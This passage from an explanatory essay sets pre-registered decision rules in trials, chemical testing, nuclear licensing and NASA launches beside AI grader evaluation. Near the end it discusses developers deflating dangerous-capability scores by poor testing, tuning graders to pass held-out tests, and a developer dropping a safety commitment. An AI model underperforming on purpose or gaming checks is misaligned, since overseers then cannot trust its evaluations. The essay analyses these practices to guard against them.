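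In an invented example where the two trials diverge, one has Z = 1.6 halfway through and its twin has Z = −1.0. On its own trend, the first has θ = 1.6/√0.5 = 2.26 and a 67 per cent chance of success, well above the limit. The twin's trend is −1.41, so the pooled value is 0.42, which lowers the first trial's chance to 19 per cent, just below the limit.

The futility analysis of EMERGE and ENGAGE used data up to late December 2018, but participants continued to attend assessments until March. In October 2019, Biogen announced that the larger dataset had changed the results. In EMERGE, people on the high dose had declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, people on the high dose had declined slightly more than those on placebo.

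Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to dosing. For safety, people with a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling at first received a lower maximum dose. The company raised this limit during the trials, but fewer ENGAGE participants received the full course because that trial had enrolled faster. Those who did had results closer to those in EMERGE. The FDA's clinical reviewers were broadly persuaded and regarded EMERGE as strong evidence.

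The agency's statistical reviewer disagreed, as did many outside researchers. They objected that the dosing explanation came from subgroups examined after the results were known, and that ENGAGE was a failed trial in its own right. Brain swelling, a common side effect at the high dose, may also have revealed to some patients and doctors who was receiving the drug. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

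In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through its accelerated pathway. It treated amyloid removal as a sign of likely benefit and required another trial to confirm that patients did better. The European Medicines Agency refused approval that December, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage to participants in clinical trials. In 2024, Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether patients did better. The company said it was redirecting resources, not acting on safety or efficacy concerns.

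It is therefore still unknown whether the March decision was a false stop. If aducanumab slows the disease, the stop interrupted treatment for people it was helping and caused years of delay. Two later antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline modestly in large trials, which makes a benefit from aducanumab more plausible. If aducanumab does not work, stopping was the right decision, though the rule behind it was based on a poor assumption. The stop also made the evidence harder to interpret, because many participants never reached their 18-month assessment under treatment. The two trials might still have disagreed if they had run to the end, but early stopping would not have been a possible cause.

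A team that adopts a futility rule should therefore simulate what happens when the rule's assumptions fail, in this case when the two trials have different effects. It should also decide beforehand how to handle data that arrive after the cut-off, and who will analyse them if the programme stops.

### Two tests out of three for skin allergy

Companies must find out whether a chemical can cause skin allergy, and for decades they tested this on guinea pigs and mice. In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted Guideline 497, which replaces the animal test with "defined approaches". A defined approach fixes the sources of information and the procedure for turning them into a prediction, so the person applying it makes the prediction without expert judgement.

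The simplest of them is the "2 out of 3" rule. It uses three laboratory tests, each covering a different stage in the development of an allergy. They check whether the chemical binds to protein fragments, whether it switches on a defensive response in skin cells, and whether it activates cells that resemble immune cells. A laboratory first runs two of the tests. If they agree, their result is the prediction; otherwise, the third test decides.

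If each test were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more often:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent

The third test would be necessary in only 32 per cent of cases. Real errors overlap, because some chemicals, such as those that dissolve poorly, can give wrong results in more than one test. The OECD compared the rule's predictions with earlier results from mice and from people. The rule's balanced accuracy was above 80 per cent in both comparisons. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of allergens classified correctly and the share of harmless chemicals classified correctly.

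The guideline also treats results near a cut-off as borderline, because repeated runs of the same chemical vary. In the protein-binding test, a chemical is positive if it depletes more than 6.38 per cent of the protein fragments on average, but any value from 4.95 to 8.32 per cent is borderline. A chemical that depletes 7 per cent is therefore positive by the test's own cut-off, but the result does not count towards the two out of three. If the other two tests agree, their shared result becomes the prediction. If they disagree, or if either is also borderline, the prediction is inconclusive, and an assessor can use the results only alongside other evidence.

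The borderline ranges come from the variation that laboratories observed when they validated the tests. The OECD in effect measured the noise floor first and then wrote it into the rule, which is the order Zhu and Zhang recommended after their own gates failed. Using the same range for every company and chemical also makes it hard to present a weak positive as a clear one.

Companies that accept these constraints can use the same test results in several countries. Under the OECD's system for the mutual acceptance of data, if a test is done in one member country to the guideline and to good laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept the data. Each country still decides what to do about a chemical that causes allergies.

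### Acceptance criteria before nuclear fuel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a combined licence to build and operate a nuclear plant. The licence contains a long list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. The owner may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria. American regulators previously required separate permits for construction and operation, so an owner could spend billions on a reactor before learning whether it would be allowed to run.

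Each entry links a commitment in the design to a check and a criterion. For example, the commitment may be that a set of pipes will hold its pressure. The check is a test with water above the normal operating pressure, and the criterion is a report concluding that the results conform to the engineering code. For each entry, the owner notifies the NRC that it has completed the work and explains how. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the work themselves. Members of the public can request a hearing before fuel loading if they can show that the plant does not, or will not, meet a criterion.

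Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to complete the whole process. The NRC issued their licences in February 2012, and Unit 3 eventually had about 400 entries to complete. During construction, NRC inspectors found that workers had not kept some safety-related electrical cables far enough apart, and the company had to correct the work. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 on 3 August 2022, and fuel loading began that October. The finding for Unit 4 followed in July 2023. Both units entered service about seven years late and far over budget, mainly because of construction problems.

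The criteria changed during those ten years. The company obtained well over a hundred amendments to the licences as it found that parts of the plant could not, or need not, match the original description. But it had to apply for each change, give its reasons and obtain the NRC's approval. This process is slower than a company revising its own safety policy, and it leaves a public record of the earlier criterion.

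ITAAC show only that the owner has built the plant described in the licence. The NRC judged the design safe earlier, on the basis of decades of engineering analysis and experiments. A team can write "the pipes hold this pressure" as a criterion because engineers know what pressure the pipes will face and what happens if they fail.

### What AI evaluation mostly lacks

Before governments agreed on a rule for combining skin allergy tests, laboratories had established how each test relates to allergies and how much its readings vary. Developers of AI systems seldom have such knowledge. For an automated grader, or a quick biology test of a language model, the calibration gate is supposed to fund the work of acquiring it. A strict rule cannot make up for the lack of that knowledge.

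The speed of AI development makes the gap harder to close. A chemical stays the same while laboratories spend years validating a test for it, and the Vogtle licences described one reactor design for a decade, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. AI evaluators therefore probably cannot copy the OECD's procedure in full, though they can still derive a borderline range from a short pilot, which takes days rather than years.

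The cases also differ in who makes the decision. At Vogtle, the NRC decided whether the owner could load fuel, and in British trials the funder can withhold the money for the main phase. Anthropic let METR review its evidence but kept the power to decide. Outside decision-makers can still be lenient, as the extension of STARFISH and the approval of aducanumab show. But a developer who wants an exception has to persuade someone with a different stake in the outcome. In the aducanumab case, the votes and the reviewers' disagreement also became public.

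Legal force matters most where stopping is expensive. The owner of Vogtle had spent tens of billions of dollars and still could not load fuel without the regulator's approval. No comparable law makes a frontier AI developer wait for a regulator to find that a model meets criteria fixed in advance. Funding calibration is a smaller decision that doesn't need a statute. A laboratory can give control of the large study's budget to someone who does not report to the grader's developers, and let that person release the money only when the results meet the table's conditions for "go".

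## When should a rule set in advance be changed or overruled?

The calibration study's budget holder will eventually get a result that the table handles badly. Suppose the grader disagrees with the experts on 12 of the 50 transcripts, which means "stop", and someone then notices that eight of the 12 are in Welsh, a language nobody intended the grader to read. The budget holder can follow the table and perhaps reject a sound grader, or make an exception, in which case the table's known error rates no longer apply.

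### Obeying the table or using judgement

A binding rule is most useful when people have reasons to continue that have nothing to do with the evidence. By the time a result arrives, the team may have worked on the grader for months, promised it to colleagues and run short of time to build another. Almost any result can then look good enough. The people who set the threshold did not know whom it would disappoint, so their standard is easier to trust.

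One argument for discretion is that a table covers only the faults its writers foresaw, and a team bound by it must follow even a bad threshold. Zhu and Zhang's replay gate, for example, would have stopped every arrangement they tried.

How good the judgement has to be depends on the costs. At the earlier prices, a false stop loses 80 units, a false go loses 20, and 40 per cent of graders are good. Of the graders that fail the one-shot rule, only about 8 per cent are good. Let h be the probability that a manager overrules the "stop" for a good grader, and f the probability for a poor one. The average gain from allowing this is

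0.4 × 0.122 × 80 × h − 0.6 × 0.955 × 20 × f ≈ 3.9h − 11.5f

Overruling therefore breaks even only if the manager is about three times as likely to rescue a good grader as a poor one. A manager who rescues half the good graders adds about 0.8 units per programme if they also rescue a tenth of the poor ones, but loses about 1.5 units if they rescue 30 per cent of them. A manager who always continues loses about 7.5 units, which leaves the laboratory worse off than if it had commissioned the study without a pilot. Discretion helps only if the manager knows something that the count leaves out, such as the language of the eight transcripts.

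*Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* describes progression criteria as "guidelines rather than strict rules". A red result marks a major problem that may have no remedy, but it need not end plans for a trial. Researchers may take account of events they could not foresee, and may redefine a criterion if a change to the pilot has made it a poor guide. They should still set the criteria before the pilot begins, because otherwise they may be too optimistic about feasibility, and they should report every change and the reasons for it.

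This advice has a weakness, because fixing the criteria beforehand gives little protection against optimism if a team can explain away any red result. The advice suits an external pilot better than a grader because such a pilot mainly tests how to run a trial, is usually too small for a firm statistical verdict, and often turns up problems with a practical remedy. The researchers also have to persuade a funder to pay for the main trial, so someone else reviews their explanation. A laboratory that funds its own calibration study may have no outside review.

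The advice comes from a review of publications, a study of funding applications, interviews, a survey, and workshops with 15 outside advisers. These methods can show what experienced researchers do and recommend, but not whether treating criteria as guidelines improves trials.

The recommendations also separate whether a trial is feasible ("can we?") from whether the researchers will go ahead ("will we?"). The budget holder can likewise keep the verdict and overrule only the action that follows from it. The record would then show that the grader failed its gate with 12 disagreements, and that the laboratory continued because eight of them were in Welsh. With both facts on record, the grader can't later be cited as having passed, and readers can count how often the laboratory makes exceptions. Since a pilot costs 2 units, the best way to continue is probably to run one on a new sample without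 Welsh transcripts.

### Four kinds of change

Changing the rule needs more care than overruling it once. The steps required depend on why the team wants the change and which results it already knows.

| Reason for the change | What to record | Does it need fresh data? |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the plan, found before anyone sees a result | The old and new wording, the date, and which runs had not yet happened | No |
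| A broken instrument | The fault, the evidence for it apart from the disappointing result, and the runs it affected | Yes, for the affected runs |
| New independent evidence about the right threshold | Both thresholds, the evidence, who produced it, and which results the team already knew | Yes, if the team already knows the result that the new threshold would judge |
| A result that missed the threshold | The verdict under the original threshold, and the reason for the new one | Always |

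Repairs are easy to abuse because people look for faults mainly after a bad result. The team should therefore ask whether it would have made the same repair after a good one. For example, if the grader returns blank labels for a fifth of the transcripts, the repair is justified whether the count was 5 or 15. The team is more likely to treat good and bad results alike if it lists the validity checks in advance and runs them before anyone compares the labels.

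### An amendment log for a study of AI agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how groups of AI agents behave when they bet against each other or respond to rewards. Qian recorded the predictions, pass marks and decision rule in a log of dated entries in a public software repository. A column headed "Blind to" lists the runs that had not yet taken place when Qian made each entry. The log contains three amendments.

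The first was trivial. The provider's models rejected a setting that controls how random their replies are, so Qian dropped it before any run.

The second corrected an error that would have made one prediction impossible to confirm. It concerned two agents who each receive a signal that is useless alone, although the two signals together reveal the result of a coin toss. To pass, the pair had to gain at least 0.347 nats from combining their signals, which is half the information in a fair coin toss. (A nat is a unit of information.) But the plan combined the agents' answers by multiplying their probabilities. An agent with a useless signal gives heads and tails 50 per cent each, so the product is

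0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for heads, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for tails

which rescales to 50 per cent each. Perfect agents would have gained nothing and failed. Qian noticed this while writing the software, before any run of the main experiments, and changed the method so that a single agent saw both signals. The pass mark stayed the same, and the measured gain was 0.621 nats. No result existed when Qian made the correction, so it needed no fresh data.

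The third amendment came after half of the main study had run. In the betting market, the software could read only 36 per cent of the agents' bets, because many agents ran out of space before stating one. It replaced the rest with equal bets on every outcome. In another part, the prompt contained a signal after a statement that the agent did not see it. Qian fixed both faults and repeated only the affected parts. Qian kept two sets of results that had passed the validity checks, so a second run could not change them.

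Qian describes all three amendments as blind to outcomes, but according to the log, the third was blind only to the results of the repeat, since Qian had already seen the faulty first attempt. The study's closest pass was on its main prediction, which allowed a deviation of at most 0.05 nats. The largest deviation was 0.0457, in one of the parts that Qian ran again. The plan's own checks had flagged the faults, which is a good reason to accept the repeat. Qian also published the models' replies so that others can examine them.

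Qian left another drafting error uncorrected because the results were already in. The plan compared two ways to steer a population of agents and took its noise floor from conditions in which the agents stayed spread out, but they bunched together in all nine conditions, so the noise floor was undefined. At one setting, reducing a competing reward moved the agents exactly onto the target in all eight runs, while increasing the reward for reaching the target by the same amount did nothing. Qian could have chosen a new noise floor and claimed a result there, but reported the comparison as inconclusive and labelled the pattern exploratory.

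### A new measure and 300 fresh questions

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents whose search tool stops returning anything useful. The agents nearly always recognised the results as useless, but most kept searching. The researchers amended their plan twenty times, mostly to add models or experiments, and they list six deviations from it.

The researchers' most important change was to the measure. The registered measure compared how often an agent stops searching after four or five failed results with how often it stops after one or two. If the tool fails from the start, a longer run of failures also means more time has passed. An agent that ignores the results and stops late can therefore score well, and a simulated one scored 0.5. They had predicted that a larger model would score near zero when told how many steps it had, but it scored 0.32.

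The new measure compares agents at the same step, after histories with and without an earlier useful result. The larger model scored 0.00 on it. The new measure is better reasoned, but a sceptic could fairly object that the researchers replaced a measure that contradicted their account with one that supported it, and that they defined the new one after seeing earlier results on the same questions. They therefore registered it as the main measure for a new test on 300 questions they had never used, and all 19 predictions passed. They still list the original prediction as a failure.

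Another amendment loosened a threshold before the runs it governed. The researchers wanted to show that combining two methods was not much worse than using either alone. They first allowed a loss of 0.02 in the success rate, then widened this to 0.05 when they froze the amendment. All 12 comparisons passed, but the lowest confidence limit was a loss of 0.023, so at least one would have failed under the narrower margin. The change was legitimate because it came before the results and matched the margin elsewhere in the study. Without the researchers' disclosure, readers could not tell that the change affected the outcome.

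Zhang and colleagues also declined to count some favourable results. One agent met the criterion on the new measure but failed the validity check. It had called 89 per cent of a working tool's results useless, and the limit was 50, so they did not interpret its pass. After the runs, they found that some agents had copied a template into their answers. They repaired all such answers in the same way but kept the raw results as the main ones, even for a test that passed only after the repair.

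### NASA's hydrogen limit

NASA raised a safety limit between the first two flights of its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. Liquid hydrogen leaks from the seals where the fuel lines meet the rocket, and NASA limits how much hydrogen gas may collect in the cavity around them. Such leaks delayed the uncrewed first flight, Artemis I, which launched in November 2022. *NASA has a new problem to fix* (Clark, 2026) reports that NASA later raised the limit from 4 to 16 per cent. The old limit was a conservative rule from the Space Shuttle programme. Casey Handmer, a critic quoted by the blog Behind the Black, points out that 4 per cent is also the lowest concentration at which hydrogen burns in air.

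NASA officials confirmed the new limit at a news conference on 3 February 2026. Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026) reports that the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, said NASA had set it after Artemis I. Officials said that engineers had studied the cavity and its purge, the gas NASA blows through it, and that an outside agency had introduced hydrogen to find out when it would ignite. They said it would not ignite at 16 per cent. The magazine Aerospace America attributes this account to Blackwell-Thompson, while Clark attributes nearly the same words to John Honeycutt, the chair of the mission management team. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* lists both as speakers.

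The leaks of 2022 probably prompted the review, so the limit may have been changed because it had not been met. The change was still more than a relaxation, because the tests could have failed to support it. If the hydrogen had ignited at 8 per cent, NASA would have had no case for raising the limit to 16 per cent. The tests also measured the danger the limit is meant to prevent, under conditions closer to those in the rocket. A purge drives air out of the cavity, so hydrogen that would burn in the open may not burn there.

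NASA had made the change before the Artemis II rehearsal on 2 February, and the launch team kept to it. When the concentration reached 16 per cent during fuelling, the team stopped and reversed the flow. When it exceeded 16 per cent again late in the practice countdown, the clock stopped with 5 minutes and 15 seconds left. Dunn (2026) reports in *NASA pushes for March lunar mission after fixing dangerous hydrogen leak* that technicians replaced the seals and a second fuelling test later that month succeeded. The mission launched on 1 April, according to Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026).

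The officials' reported remarks are too brief to establish how safe 16 per cent is. They do not include the number of ignition attempts. If the agency had tried 30 times without success, for example, the true chance of ignition per attempt could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the tests did not go above 16 per cent, the limit may also leave no margin for a sensor that reads low, or for hydrogen that escapes from the cavity into open air.

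Clark makes a different criticism, that NASA spent the three years between the flights getting used to a larger leak instead of fixing it. This could be fair even if 16 per cent is safe, because raising the limit does not stop the seals leaking. The leak on 2 February exceeded even the new limit. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has since promised to redesign the connections. Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) describes tests of a two-seal version for Artemis III.

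### Who should decide

An outside agency tested the hydrogen, but NASA decided what the result meant for its own launches. Large clinical trials often give that kind of judgement to an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians who neither run the trial nor have a stake in its result. Before the trial begins, a charter sets out when the committee will meet and which results should make it consider recommending a stop. A separate statistician shows the committee the results for each treatment, which the researchers and the sponsor do not see. The committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, revealing as little as it can about the results.

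The researchers can amend the protocol for good reasons, such as slow recruitment, but they cannot fit it to the results because they have not seen them. The committee knows the results but cannot rewrite the protocol. It can still use judgement, for instance when another trial of the same drug reports an unexpected harm.

Independent data monitoring committees usually only advise, and the sponsor often appoints and pays their members. They also can't be relied on to correct a badly designed rule. The aducanumab trials had an independent committee, but their futility analysis still depended on the assumption that the drug would have similar effects in both trials.

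A rule gives much weaker protection if its author can drop it when it threatens to become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its commitment to restrict unsafe models. Publishing the change lets others criticise it but not prevent it. To be believed, an author can require an outsider's consent to any change, or apply changes only to systems that nobody has tested yet. For a funding gate, tightening a threshold should require consent as well as loosening it, because a sceptic could otherwise tighten the rule to get rid of a grader.

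The laboratory can copy the committee's separation on a small scale. A colleague from another team keeps the decision table and the experts' labels. The developers may propose corrections to the table until they hand over the finished grader. The colleague then compares the labels, applies the table and sends the count to the budget holder. If the budget holder wants to make an exception, the original verdict stays on the record.

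### Tuning to a known threshold

A team can also get around a rule without changing it, by adjusting the grader or the test to meet the threshold. The simplest way is to revise the grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the experts on the 50 test transcripts. A held-out test prevents this by using cases the developers have never seen. Zhang and colleagues used a held-out test for their software that makes an agent answer after five useless results in a row. They chose the number five using 100 development questions and tested it on 300 others.

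Choosing easier transcripts for the test can be just as effective. Suppose a poor grader disagrees with the experts on 5 per cent of easy transcripts and 45 per cent of hard ones. If the laboratory's transcripts are half easy and half hard, the grader's true disagreement rate is 25 per cent. With 25 transcripts of each kind, it has a 3 per cent chance of a "go" under the 7-disagreement rule. With 40 easy transcripts and 10 hard ones, the same grader has a 69 per cent chance under the same rule. The person who keeps the labels should therefore draw the sample.

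A developer has the opposite incentive when it tests a model for dangerous abilities, because a low score lets it avoid adding stronger safeguards. It can keep the score down by testing the model poorly. Unseen questions do not solve this problem, since the developer isn't trying to teach the model the answers. A better remedy is an outside tester who tries to get the highest score possible and has the access and time to do so.

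Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to tune a system to meet it, but easier for whoever holds the secret to change the threshold. Publishing the threshold and hiding the test cases is usually better. If the threshold has to stay secret, an outsider can keep a dated copy and release it with the result.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Developers learn something about the hidden cases from each verdict, so a team that submits one revised grader after another can gradually tune its graders to those cases. The keeper should log every attempt and retire transcripts after use.

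A published history of attempts and changes lets outsiders look for patterns across entries. Suppose a laboratory has changed its thresholds ten times, and nine of the changes made a "go" easier. If changes in both directions were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would favour a "go" only about 1 per cent of the time. The first thresholds might all have been too strict, so this would not prove bad faith, but it would be a good reason to ask what evidence the laboratory had for each change and which results it already knew.
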